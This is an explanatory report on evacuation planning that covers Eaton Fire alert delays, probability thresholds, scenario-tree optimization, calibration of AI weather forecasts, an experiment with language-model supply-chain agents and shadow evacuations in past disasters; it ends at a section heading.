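LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials* lists the reasons, besides the grounded aircraft, that Citygate, the firm the fire department hired, gave for finding that the order was not delayed. Crews were concentrated on the eastern front when the reports of westward spread came in, and maps of the fire's progress don't show it directly affecting the western neighborhoods at that time. Citygate thinks downed power lines probably caused the fires reported west of Lake Avenue before 1 a.m. McChrystal Group also stressed that the alerts went out before the front crossed Lake Avenue, and noted that none of the locations in the 911 calls from around 10:50 p.m. appear in the state's records of damaged buildings.

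Critics point to earlier warning signs. The Fire Safety Research Institute's timeline puts the fire's first spread west almost six hours before any alert to West Altadena, but it doesn't analyze why the alerts came so late. Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that the Citygate report again blamed mostly extreme conditions.

One part of the critics' case is now weaker. McChrystal Group originally reported that firefighters recalled suggesting, a little before midnight, that the foothills of Altadena be evacuated as far west as La Cañada. Commanders did not recall this. PBS SoCal described an hours-long delay between the suggestion and the alerts. The May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) adds that the call in question took place at 11:23 p.m., and that text messages sent minutes later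 named only two zones, both already under orders. The texts don't mention Altadena or La Cañada. Someone may still have raised Altadena in the call, but the claim depends on the firefighters' memory.

Los Angeles Times reporters Toohey and Jarvie wrote in 2025 that the alerts could have been late because of either an error in the chain of command or a technical failure in sending them. McChrystal Group's account suggests that the cause was a decision rather than a technical failure. The county's emergency management office received no instruction to send any Eaton Fire alert between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., because the fire department believed that every area at risk already had one. After the instruction came at about 3:00, the alert took another 25 minutes to go out.

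Most of the disagreement is over what counts as the fire's arrival. The alert gave West Altadena about an hour and 48 minutes of lead time if the fire arrived with the main front, but it was two and a half hours late if the fire arrived with the first burning building. The first burning building is the better measure for residents, because in 65 mph winds a burning house can set the next one alight long before the front arrives, whether an ember or a power line started it.

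The later state reviews don't settle the question. MyNewsLA reports that, according to the state auditors, officials struggled to see which areas were at risk because of the fire's rapid spread, the wind and the lack of aerial intelligence. The Fire Safety Research Institute's second report, released in October 2026, found problems with evacuation coordination and commanders' knowledge of the situation, but no single point of failure (*Read the Full Incident Analysis of the January 2025 Southern California Fires*). The report drew on interviews with nearly 300 people from 22 agencies. Some agencies gave incomplete information and some operational records were sparse, according to Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*.

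### What a probability threshold would have implied

Commanders seem to have asked whether the fire was moving into West Altadena. Under the cost-loss rule, they would have estimated the chance that it would get there before people could leave, and ordered an evacuation if that chance was high enough.

Suppose 20,000 people lived in the zones that had received no alert. Moving them at night, through smoke and past fallen trees, might cause 0.5 deaths, close to Rita's rate per person. At $100 per person, the trip would cost $2 million, equivalent to 0.2 deaths, so C is 0.7. If an early order would have saved 9 of the 18 people who died, the threshold is 0.7/9, or about 8 percent. If it would have saved only 3, because many of the 18 were old, asleep or unable to travel alone, the threshold is about 23 percent.

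Nobody can know what probability a good forecaster would have given that night, but an invented starting figure shows how the evidence should have changed it. If the chance at 10 p.m. was 5 percent, and reports like those between 10:22 and 10:50 are three times as likely when a fire is about to reach an area as when it isn't, the reports would have raised the chance to about 14 percent, even though some may have been mistaken. That is enough for an order at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. If commanders had then learned of a burning building at 12:55 a.m., and such news is ten times as likely when the fire is coming, the chance would have risen to about 61 percent, well above both thresholds. On these numbers, the order should have gone out at about 11 p.m. under the lower threshold or 1 a.m. under the higher one, roughly four and a half or two and a half hours before it did.

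This calculation relies on hindsight. The number of deaths is known only because the fire came, and the building that burned at 12:55 was confirmed from damage records, so commanders may not have known about it. The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of an earlier order. The sheriff's department was already short of vehicles, and deputies sent west of Lake Avenue could not have helped people on the eastern side, where the fire was known to be burning.

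A warning is much easier to justify than an order. If a warning had led a tenth of the residents to leave and others to stay awake and pack, its expected harm would have been about 0.07 deaths. If it would have saved 3 people when the fire arrived, it was justified once the chance of the fire arriving exceeded about 2 percent. West Altadena was next to zones under orders, in a windstorm, with no aircraft monitoring the fire. By 10:50 p.m. the chance that the fire would reach it was surely higher than 2 percent, so the lack of any warning is harder to defend than the timing of the order.

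An AI planner could have made the same mistake if it had treated a lack of reports as evidence of safety. When aircraft were grounded, commanders should have become less sure where the fire was and assigned a higher probability of fire to zones that nobody was watching. The fire department has since adopted satellite data from FireGuard, a National Guard program, and is testing a commercial satellite service for use when aircraft can't fly. A planner would need that data too, along with a rule for raising its estimates when it loses a data source. Designers could test that rule by switching off the aerial data in a simulated fire and checking whether the planner orders people out earlier or later.

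## How can a planner prepare for many possible futures at once?

A probability threshold suits one zone facing one danger. A hurricane threatens dozens of zones, and a track that hits one county usually spares another, so officials have to choose the orders together. The average forecast can mislead them when the possible tracks diverge. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) plots forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi, a 2025 storm, from the European weather center's ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts of how a storm may develop. Some days ahead, the tracks split into separate clusters. An average track would have run between the clusters, where few of the forecasts put the storm. A planner can instead keep all the tracks and look for orders that work tolerably well across them.

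### From an ensemble to a tree of orders

The Integrated Scenario-based Evacuation (ISE) framework helps planners prepare for many possible hurricane scenarios at once. Davidson and colleagues built it as a chain of models, with each model's output used as input to the next.

1. **Storms.** A weather model runs many times with slightly different starting conditions and physics. Each run is one scenario.
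2. **Floods and winds.** For each scenario, a river model calculates the runoff from the rain, and a coastal model calculates surge, tide and waves. Together they give water levels and wind speeds across the region.
3. **Households.** A behavioral model predicts who decides to leave, and when, as the storm and the orders develop.
4. **Traffic.** A road model sends those households out by routes they choose themselves, until no driver could do better by switching.
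5. **Orders.** An optimization program searches for the orders that minimize a combination of risk and travel time over all the scenarios.

The last three steps form a two-level problem, in which officials choose the orders and residents then choose how to respond. The program can't directly put 2,000 vehicles on a road at noon, but it can test an order to evacuate a zone at ten and use the household and traffic models to predict how many vehicles would be on that road at noon. It has to run both models on every candidate set of orders before scoring it, which makes the search slow. Errors in the predicted response also distort the recommended orders.

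The program produces a tree because officials don't have to decide everything at the start. Yang, Davidson and colleagues, in *Scenario-Based Hazard Trees for Depicting Resolution of Hurricane Uncertainty over Time*, point out that uncertainty about a storm shrinks as it approaches, but so does the ability to evacuate. The tree branches wherever a new forecast will distinguish possible storms that looked alike until then, and it gives orders for each branch.

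In an invented example, a storm has a 40 percent chance of striking North County, a 30 percent chance of striking South County and a 30 percent chance of missing both. A forecast due in twelve hours will show which will happen. Evacuating either county does harm equal to 4 deaths, and a strike on a county that was never ordered to evacuate kills 45 people. North clears quickly, so if its order comes twelve hours late, a strike kills only 1 person. South's evacuation depends on two bridges, so with the same delay a strike there kills 30.

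| Plan | Order now | Order in 12 hours | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the likeliest track | North | Nobody | 17.5 |
| Plan for the likeliest track, then plan again | North | South, if the storm is heading there | 14.2 |
| One fixed plan for all tracks | North and South | Nobody | 8 |
| Tree | South | North, if the storm is heading there | 6 |

The tree's plan first evacuates the county that the storm is less likely to hit, because that county's evacuation can't be delayed. A rule that ranks places only by their probability of being hit would not produce this plan.

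A full scenario tree grows fast, reaching 2¹² = 4,096 end points if a new forecast arrives every six hours for three days and the tree splits in two each time. *Multi-stage Stochastic Programming Methods for Adaptive Disaster Relief Logistics Planning* (2022), which concerns hurricane supplies, describes a method that takes less computation, called a rolling horizon. In each period, the program combines everything after the present into one later stage, solves this simpler problem, carries out only the decisions for the current period, and starts again when the next forecast arrives. This method may miss the value of a decision whose benefits appear only two or three forecasts later.

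### How the program makes the scenarios agree

ISE keeps the tree and makes it manageable with progressive hedging, which first solves each scenario separately, so many computers can work at the same time. Each resulting plan assumes perfect knowledge of where the storm will hit and evacuates only those places. Officials can't follow these plans because they don't know which scenario they are in until the forecasts diverge. Until then, their decisions have to be the same in every scenario they can't yet tell apart. Progressive hedging therefore adjusts the separate plans to bring their early decisions closer together.

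Suppose officials must decide now how many buses to bring in. In one scenario the ideal number is 90, in another, equally likely, it is 30, and the loss in each is half the square of the distance from the ideal. The average request is x̄ = 60. The program now solves each scenario again with two charges added to its loss:

fₛ(x) + wₛx + (ρ/2)(x − x̄)²

Here fₛ(x) is the loss in scenario s if x buses come. The last term penalizes any distance from the average, and ρ sets how strongly. The price wₛ changes by ρ(xₛ − x̄) after every round, so it keeps rising in a scenario where the request stays above the average and becomes a subsidy in one where the request stays below. With ρ = 0.5, the requests move from 90 and 30 to 70 and 50, then to about 67 and 53, then 64 and 56, and eventually settle at 60.

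Evacuation orders are harder because each zone either gets an order or doesn't. For yes-or-no decisions like these, progressive hedging may not find the best plan, and the plans for different scenarios may keep differing until the programmer adds a tie-breaking rule. People still use it because it usually finds good plans quickly.

Slow software has been a practical obstacle. Foster writes in *Automation and Runtime Improvements for the Incident-based Scenario Evacuation (ISE) Collection* that the research version of the evacuation model took 36 hours to run, during which the National Hurricane Center would have replaced the forecast six times. The model consisted of scripts in five programming languages that passed Excel files to one another. Foster's company, Disaster Tech, was rewriting it and expected a run to take about two and a half hours, short enough to finish between forecasts.

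### The Isabel and Florence tests

Researchers have tested ISE by replaying past hurricanes. In *Hurricane evacuations in the face of uncertainty*, Yang, Davidson and colleagues (2019) used Hurricane Isabel to compare three features of a plan. A robust plan accounts for many scenarios, as the fixed plan for North and South does. An adaptive plan also includes decisions to be made later, as the tree does. Under repeated planning, officials rerun the whole calculation with each new forecast.

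The study concludes that all three should reduce both the number of people at risk and the number of unnecessary orders and trips. A simpler change, such as ordering earlier, usually reduces one but increases the other. The size of the benefit depended on how uncertain the storm was and how it developed. Likewise, in the two-county example, if the forecast in twelve hours added no information, the tree would order both counties out at once and do no better than the fixed plan.

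A later study, *Evaluation of Hurricane Evacuation Order Plans*, compared three North Carolina evacuation plans for Hurricane Florence in 2018: the orders that officials gave, the orders that ISE would have recommended, and a reference plan made with perfect knowledge of the storm. It scored each plan on risk to the population, travel time, and time spent away from home, first against Florence as it happened and then against 21 other realistic versions of the storm. The extra versions reduce the role of luck, since a careless plan can score well if it happens to suit one storm.

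The study found that the official evacuation was quite good and that ISE could have improved on it. The second finding is less certain, because the study used ISE's own models both to build the recommended plan and to score all three plans. If those models overstate how many people obey an order, ISE will rely on orders too much and its plan will score too well. The first finding is less open to this problem, because the officials had not fitted their plan to the models.

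### AI forecasts as inputs

Blanton, Dresback and colleagues (2020) reported in the companion paper on ISE's storm, flood and wind models that the flood and wind maps for Isabel depended heavily on the accuracy of the weather simulation. AI has improved weather forecasting more than any other part of this process. From the start of the 2026 season to September 6, Google DeepMind's model beat the National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate in forecasting storm strength.

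Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Officials who must decide 72 hours ahead can therefore have roughly the forecast accuracy they used to have 48 hours ahead.

AI models also produce many more scenarios. DeepMind's system generates a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip, and the company raised the number of forecasts in its ensemble from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. A storm with a 1 in 100 chance is absent from a 50-forecast ensemble about 60 percent of the time, so a planner would often give it no weight. It appears about ten times in an ensemble of 1,000.

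The flood, household and traffic models are much slower, so a planner still has to choose which storms to run through them. Choosing 20 at random would again discard most of the rare storms. It would be better to group similar storms, keep the ones that flood each zone worst, and give each remaining storm the combined weight of the storms it represents.

### Calibration matters more than average accuracy

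A planner acts on the probabilities that an ensemble of forecasts implies, and these can be wrong even when the model's average error is small. Suppose a zone floods if winds exceed 96 knots at landfall, and officials would order an evacuation at a 20 percent chance of flooding. Two models produce ensembles centered on 90 knots. Model X's errors have a standard deviation of 12 knots, but its ensemble members have a standard deviation of only 6 knots. Model Y's errors and ensemble members both have a standard deviation of 15 knots.

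Model X is more accurate than Model Y, but its members imply a 16 percent chance of a flood when floods follow such forecasts 31 percent of the time, so the planner doesn't order an evacuation. Model Y's members imply a 34 percent chance, which matches how often floods follow its forecasts, and the planner gives the order.

Forecasters measure this with the spread-skill ratio, the spread of the members divided by the size of the actual errors. A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of about 1. Model X's is 0.5. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports a ratio near 1 for the AI weather model of the same name, though its members spread too little between one and eight days ahead, when most evacuation decisions are made. The members of GenCast, an older DeepMind model, mostly spread too much. These figures are averages over the world's weather, nearly all of it far from any hurricane.

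Chalumeau and colleagues compared cyclone forecasts from DeepMind's general weather model, FGN, with those from the European physics-based ensemble. In 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to a storm's actual positions for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate range, and the study found errors in its calibration. The European ensemble predicted peak winds more accurately. The wind's force on the sea grows with roughly the square of its speed, so a forecast with winds 10 percent too weak would understate that force by 19 percent, and a planner's map could show a zone as dry when it will flood.

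The test is also less informative about false alarms, because it included only storms that reached hurricane strength. An ensemble could often predict hurricanes that never formed without lowering its score, and a planner needs to know how often that happens.

In August 2026, the European center introduced a fix for its own AI model, which had badly underestimated storm strength. In tests on 2025 storms, the fix cut the error to a third. But it applied only to the model's single best forecast, not yet to the ensembles a planner would use.

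AI forecasts can also jump from one run to the next. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in September 2026, but its early predictions swung back and forth while the Hurricane Center moved its forecast track steadily east. The center gives up a little accuracy for this steadiness because officials have to act on the forecasts. A planner that started afresh every six hours might order a county to evacuate in the morning and cancel the order by evening. Designers can prevent this by having the planner penalize reversals and average several successive runs.

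### Language models and a 50 percent chance

ISE calculates evacuation orders from probabilities. A planner built around a large language model would read the forecast and use something closer to judgment. An experiment with a simulated typhoon suggests that its response may be disproportionate.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, had language models manage the stock of a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. Goods from the factory reached the importer through a port. On day 11, all four companies received a warning of a 50 percent chance that the port would close. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70 percent or lowered it to 30. If the port closed, it closed on day 17 for three days. Each of four models ran the whole chain under ten different patterns of customer demand, with and without the warning.

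For comparison, the researchers used a formula that raises only the importer's stock target, and only by the expected shortage. The closure would leave the importer 12 units short, so a warning that puts the chance of closure at 50 percent raises the target by 6. When the update pointed toward a closure, the models' extra orders were 0.9 times the formula's for GPT-6.1 Terra, 1.8 times for GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.4 times for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3 times for Claude Opus 5.5.

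The warning raised the average cost of all four chains, though the increase was statistically significant only for the two Claude models. Sonnet's increase was about three times what a closure cost a well-run chain. A formula that added just half the expected shortage gained slightly from the same warnings. Even when the port did close, the warning did not lower the average cost of any language model's chain.

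A missing unit cost the companies only twice as much per day as a spare one, while a missed evacuation can do many times more harm than a false alarm, so some caution that looks excessive when ordering stock would be sensible in an evacuation. The companies also ordered stock every day, which gave each model repeated chances to add a little more, whereas a zone usually needs only one evacuation order. The researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting with a single prompt. They also cite a study in which models read hurricane forecasts for ports and often set the alert level too low, so planners cannot assume that a language model will always err toward caution.

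Two details of the experiment would matter more for an AI planner. After the update that the storm was turning away, the formula cut its orders below normal, but three of the models still ordered more than usual. In those three models' chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly. Sonnet's wholesaler drained the importer's stock this way and left the importer short. The equivalent in an evacuation would be ordering out inland zones whose cars then fill the road that the coastal zones need.

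### When the event is not in the set

Scenario planning gives no weight to futures that planners leave out. Paradise, California, was better prepared than most towns when the Camp Fire reached it on November 8, 2018. It had evacuation zones and a plan to clear them in stages, and it had practiced making its main road one-way. According to NIST's reconstruction, embers started fires across the town ahead of the main front, so zones that were meant to leave in turn had to leave together. Flames crossed roads full of evacuees, hundreds of people sheltered in parking lots and other open ground, and 85 people died.

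The planner would have needed the option of sending people to a refuge, as well as a fast fire among its scenarios. Suppose a town has four zones, each of which needs the road for an hour. If the fire takes four hours to arrive, a staged evacuation gets everybody out. If it takes 90 minutes, only one and a half zones can get out, whatever the order. The planner can protect the rest only by sending them to refuges, and it can choose those well only if somebody has surveyed them beforehand. *A Relaxation-Based Decomposition Approach for Solving a Supported-Evacuation Problem in Wildfires* (2026), which plans transport for people who can't drive themselves out, allows for roads that become partly unusable, as a planner must for a fire like this one.

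Learned forecasts may have a similar limit for winds stronger than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues are more optimistic about the newest models, which outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than in ordinary weather. The two findings are compatible because Chalumeau and colleagues did not choose storms for being stronger than any in the training data.

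Designers can simulate extreme storms on purpose. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They found changes that gave it a track like Sandy's and lowered its central pressure by more than 20 hectopascals, which usually means stronger winds. The method also worked on four other Atlantic hurricanes. Planners could add such storms to the set, but the method shows only that a storm is plausible, not how likely it is.

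A planner also needs to detect when events fall outside its scenarios. Even if an ensemble of 50 simulated storms is perfectly calibrated, the real storm will be stronger than all of them in 1 case out of 51, so one such surprise is no cause for alarm. But if a fire keeps spreading faster than every simulated fire, the ensemble is wrong, and the planner should tell officials and stop recommending orders that rely on it.

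### Average, worst case or tail

A planner with a set of scenarios still has to combine each plan's losses across them into one score. The table below gives invented losses, in deaths or their equivalent, for three plans, each ordering more people to evacuate than the last.

| Scenario | Chance | Coast only | Coast and inland | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 70% | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Moderate strike | 25% | 6 | 12 | 40 |
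| Severe strike | 4% | 104 | 22 | 40 |
| Extreme strike | 1% | 404 | 162 | 40 |
| **Average loss** | | 12.5 | 13.9 | 40 |
| **Average of the worst 10%** | | 85 | 31 | 40 |
| **Worst case** | | 404 | 162 | 40 |

A planner who minimizes the average loss will choose the coast-only plan, which saves the most lives over many storms if the probabilities are right. If the chance of an extreme strike were 2 percent instead of 1, and the chance of a miss one percentage point lower, the average loss would be 16.5 for the coast-only plan and 15.4 for the plan that also evacuates the inland zones, so the planner would choose the second.

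Minimizing the worst case needs no probabilities, so it suits generated storms that come without any. But it selects the plan that evacuates the whole region, at a cost of 40 in every storm, because of an extreme strike that happens once in a hundred storms. The choice also depends on which storms the designers include, since one severe enough storm can force an evacuation every time. Without the extreme strike, the same rule would select the coast-and-inland plan.

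The coast-and-inland plan has the lowest tail risk, here the average of the worst 10 percent of outcomes. Statisticians call this measure conditional or average value at risk. *Bi-objective facility location under uncertainty with an application in last-mile disaster relief* (2020) explains that the measure equals the ordinary average when the tail covers all outcomes and becomes the worst case as the tail shrinks toward the single worst outcome. A designer can therefore choose a tail size between these two extremes.

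Many planners keep the average and add the tail to it, weighted by β. In the example, any β above about 0.03 favors the coast-and-inland plan over the coast-only plan. Switching adds 1.4 expected deaths per storm in return for far fewer in a catastrophe. That trade is hard to justify if the probabilities are sound, since each death counts the same whether it comes alone or with 400 others. It is easier to justify when the forecast probably understates the chance of extreme storms, as it would if its winds were too weak or its ensemble members too close together. Where the error is known, it is better to correct the forecast than to weight the tail.

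*Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (Hammerl, Jin and colleagues, 2025) plans a flood evacuation of Amager, a low-lying island in Copenhagen, by considering both the average outcome and the worst ones. Its program controls when vehicles may set off and replans at every step as demand changes. Over 10,000 simulated patterns of demand, it cut the expected time lost in queues by 27 percent compared with letting everyone leave at will.

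Their formula measures loss as delay, however, so it leads to a rule that vehicles starting nearest an exit should go first. The researchers say that the rule is easy to explain and fits common ideas of fairness. In a flood that reached the far end of the island first, it would hold back the people in most danger. Weighting the tail more heavily would not correct this, because the tail would contain only the longest delays. The abstract describes an added term for exposure to the hazard, and a planner for a real flood would need that term more than the tail.

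## Why do people leave who were not told to, and what does it do to the plan?

The Copenhagen program can cut delays because it decides when each vehicle sets off, but officials don't have that control in a real evacuation. Some residents leave before their turn, and many others leave from places that no order covers, which researchers call a shadow evacuation. They use the same roads as the people in most danger, so a planner that omits them will underestimate clearance time.

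### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave, and told everyone else within 10 miles to stay indoors. *Evacuation from a Nuclear Technological Disaster* (Zeigler, Brunn and Johnson, 1981) examines who left and where they went. Later researchers credit the three geographers with the idea of the evacuation shadow. The geographers offered their conclusions as hypotheses because they had only one such accident to study.

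In *Testimony of James H. Johnson, Jr. and Susan C. Saegert*, about the emergency plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, Johnson and Saegert (1987) say the governor's advice during the Three Mile Island accident should have moved about 3,500 people. Surveys after the accident found that as many as 200,000 people within 25 miles had left, or about 57 for every person advised to go. Parents would naturally travel with a small child, but even if each of the 3,500 took three relatives along, that would explain only 14,000 departures.

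The 200,000 figure is an upper estimate, and Johnson and Saegert were testifying for Suffolk County, which was contesting the Shoreham plan. *25 Years Later* (Gunter, 2004), an article for an anti-nuclear campaign group, summarizes a follow-up paper by Zeigler and Johnson. According to that summary, about 39 percent of people within 15 miles of Three Mile Island left. The median evacuee traveled 85 miles, and departures began to decline only about 25 miles from the plant.

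### Hurricane Irma

Phones provide a much larger record of the evacuation before Hurricane Irma in 2017. In *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*, Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021) used phone locations on August nights to infer where 807,623 Florida smartphone users lived. They counted a user as having evacuated if the phone was more than a mile from home around the time of the storm, then matched each home to the orders that covered it.

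| Order covering the home | Users | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567,832 | 187,285 | 33.0% |
| Voluntary | 114,392 | 38,524 | 33.7% |
| Mandatory | 125,399 | 72,628 | 57.9% |
| All | 807,623 | 298,437 | 37.0% |

People under a mandatory order were much more likely to leave, but far more people lived outside those zones. As a result, three in four of the users who left (225,809 of 298,437) had no mandatory order. Voluntary orders seem to have achieved very little. Departure rates were almost the same under them as in places with no order, even though officials presumably issued them in more exposed places.

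The one-mile rule would also count people on vacation as evacuees, and Darzi and colleagues acknowledge that phones without power or signal could make the dates of departure and return less precise. The totals still look about right, because a telephone poll a month after the storm found that 57 percent of people under mandatory orders and about a third of all Floridians had left.

Surveys put the unordered share of evacuees lower than the phone data do. *Understanding Evacuee Behavior* (Wong, Shaheen and Walker, 2018) reports an online survey of 645 Floridians, in which 46 percent of those without a mandatory order evacuated. Its figures imply that a little over two in five evacuees had no such order. *Evacuation decision-making* (Dambroski) reports a share of almost half, from a survey of more than 1,600 Floridians by a team under Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of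 California, Irvine. Part of the gap between the surveys and the phone data probably comes from where people lived. More than 80 percent of the responses to Wong and colleagues came from three coastal counties, while the phone data covered the whole state, including inland areas that had no orders. The Wong sample was also 94 percent white and 82 percent female.

Some of these departures were warranted. Among phone users with no order, 36.6 percent of those living less than 10 meters above sea level left, compared with 28.4 percent of those above 50 meters. People in mobile homes outside the surge zones also have good reason to leave, and Escambia County's order for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026 covered every mobile home in the county.

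The harm also depends on when people leave. About 17 percent of Irma's evacuees had gone by September 5, five days before landfall, and they can hardly have delayed anyone. The busiest day was September 9, with 26 percent of departures. Most evacuees whose orders came on September 9 or 10 had already left. Marasco, Murray-Tuite and colleagues reached a similar result in *Time To Leave*, which used Google travel times. Most of Florida's evacuation traffic seemed to set off before the start times local officials recommended. If a planner had staged Florida's evacuation zone by zone, many residents would have left before their turn.

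### Hurricane Rita

An estimated 2.5 million people left before Hurricane Rita in 2005. That was twice as many as the area's plans expected, according to Zhang, Morss and colleagues (2007) in *An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita*. Traffic backed up for up to 100 miles.

The inland departures were especially harmful because Galveston's only highway to the north, Interstate 45, runs through Houston. Communities north of Houston left too, so Galveston's residents were stuck behind them, as Public Health Watch describes in a 2026 account of the evacuation. Local governments had not yet drawn evacuation zones, so people inland could not look up whether officials wanted them to stay.

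### Why people go

The best-supported explanation is that people leave mainly because they think they are in danger, whether or not they live in an evacuation zone. Silver's team questioned people in the 60 hours before Irma's landfall and again four to six weeks later, so it did not rely only on what people remembered feeling. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of who left. Marasco and colleagues cite reviews that found the same for other kinds of hazard. But this does not explain why people outside the zones feel at risk.

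A recent disaster can prompt people to leave without being told to, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Zhang's students interviewed 120 people on the Texas coast six months after Hurricane Rita, and more than half said that Katrina had affected their decision. Only 17 of the 109 evacuees who gave a main reason for leaving named an evacuation order, either issued or imminent. The students approached people at beaches, shops and restaurants, so these percentages don't describe the whole coast. In Silver's survey, people who had suffered losses in an earlier hurricane judged their risk differently from others.

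The effect of media coverage is harder to separate from that of fear. Silver's team found that people's beliefs about their risk partly reflected how much coverage they had consumed, but frightened people also watch more news. Officials also cause some of the alarm. Before Hurricane Rita, Houston's mayor told residents, "Don't follow the example of New Orleans." He had ordered or recommended evacuation for only parts of the city, but people elsewhere in the city would have heard the same warning.

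Families tend to decide together. Of the 109 Texas evacuees, 16 gave the safety of relatives, most often children, as their main reason for leaving. David Abramson, a disaster researcher at New York University, told Public Health Watch that people often look to neighbors, family and friends more than to orders. His view is plausible and fits what evacuees say, but the evidence is mostly interviews, which can't show how many people would have stayed if their relatives had.

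The evidence on unclear zone boundaries is indirect. Fewer than a third of the people in mandatory zones in Silver's survey seemed to know that they were in one. People just outside the zones were probably confused too, but Dambroski gives no figure for them. Wong and colleagues recommend clearer boundaries to reduce shadow evacuation. In their survey, 87 percent of the people who had received a mandatory order called it extremely clear, but people nearby who received no order may still have been unsure whether it applied to them.

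The explanation with the least support is that people don't trust officials to warn them in time. Johnson and Saegert argued that the Long Island power company had almost no credibility with the public, so residents would judge the danger from other signs. Gunter notes that during the Three Mile Island accident even the governor complained of conflicting information from regulators and the plant's owner. Each argument rests on a single case. Distrust and a wish to beat the traffic explain early departures before Irma equally well. West Altadena may eventually provide better evidence, since residents who received alerts after houses were burning have an obvious reason to leave earlier next time.

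### What unordered vehicles do to a plan

In the earlier flood example, two zones share a road that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour. Zone A has 2,000 vehicles and floods after 2 hours, and zone B has 4,000 and floods after 6. Evacuating A first gets everyone out, with no time to spare.

Now suppose that 1,000 vehicles from zone C, an inland zone that the flood will miss, set off in the first two hours and mix evenly with A's. A's vehicles then get two thirds of the road's capacity, so only 1,333 of them get out and the flood catches the other 667.

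The flood also catches vehicles from Zone B, and how many depends on what happens to the vehicles caught in A. When B's turn comes, 667 vehicles from A and 333 from C are still in the queue. If A's drivers can keep going through shallow water, all 1,000 stay ahead of B, and the flood reaches 1,000 of B's vehicles before they get out. If the water stops A's vehicles for good, only C's 333 are ahead, and the flood catches about 333 of B's.

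These assumptions are mild. The 1,000 departures are 17 percent of Zone C's 6,000 vehicles, about half the rate among Floridians who were not ordered to leave before Irma. At the Irma rate, 2,000 of C's vehicles would join, A would get only half the road, and the water would catch 1,000 of A's vehicles. It is also generous to assume that vehicles from the two zones mix evenly. If C's first 1,000 vehicles enter the road ahead of A's, as inland drivers did before Rita, they fill it for the first hour and the water catches 1,000 of A's vehicles, not 667.

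A planner that assumed no unordered departures would calculate that everyone escapes if A leaves two hours before the water arrives. If it also preferred to order as late as possible, to use the latest forecast, it would order A to leave then. An order one hour earlier would have let everyone escape, because in three hours the road could carry all 3,000 vehicles from A and C, and B would still have its four hours.

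### An order can create its own shadow

Adding a fixed number of vehicles to a traffic model for people who leave without being ordered to would be wrong if that number depends on the order itself. Suppose the planner can announce zone A's evacuation in two ways. A county-wide broadcast reaches everyone in A, but it prompts 1,000 vehicles to leave zone C. A phone alert to A alone prompts only 300 vehicles to leave C, but it misses the owners of 200 of A's 2,000 vehicles, who stay and are caught. The table shows how many of A's vehicles a planner would expect the water to catch under different assumptions about C.

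| Assumed departures from C | Broadcast | Phone alert | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | Broadcast |
| 1,000 under either plan | 667 | 714 | Broadcast |
| 1,000 after the broadcast, 300 after the alert | 667 | 286 | Phone alert |

The planner that allows for 1,000 extra vehicles makes the same mistake as the one that allows for none, because both treat the number as fixed when it depends on the planner's own actions. Only a planner that predicts how each announcement changes departures picks the phone alert. The hurricane system that Davidson and colleagues built can do this in principle, because its household model takes the orders as an input, but it would need an estimate of how people respond to an order meant for somebody else.

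The figures in the table are invented, and real evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Research that Marasco and colleagues review suggests that voluntary and mandatory orders issued five hours apart contributed to severe congestion before Hurricane Floyd in 1999. But those orders probably hurried people who already meant to leave. The Irma phone data suggest that voluntary orders hardly changed the number of people who left.

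Experts in the Shoreham case disagreed about whether the location of radiation-monitoring centers would prompt people to leave who were not told to. The power company planned to check evacuees at centers about 40 miles from the plant. Johnson and Saegert argued that people would take the centers' location as a sign of where safety began, because radiation has no smell or sound and they would have few other clues. Anyone living closer to the plant than the centers might then decide to leave. The company's witness, Dennis Mileti, answered that people judge danger from emergency information, not from the location of buildings, and that the share of people leaving without being told to would fall quickly with distance from the plant. Johnson and Saegert replied that at Three Mile Island it had fallen only gradually.

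Their evidence on distance is stronger because it comes from an accident, Three Mile Island. But that accident can't settle the argument about the centers, because Thornburgh's advice didn't mention any. Surveys on Long Island, including some that the company commissioned, found that many people outside the zone said they would leave, but people tend to overstate how likely they are to evacuate. A message that sends evacuees 40 miles away when the danger extends only 10 should explain why the shelters are that far. Planners should include this explanation even if Mileti was right, since it takes little effort.

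### What nuclear regulators assume

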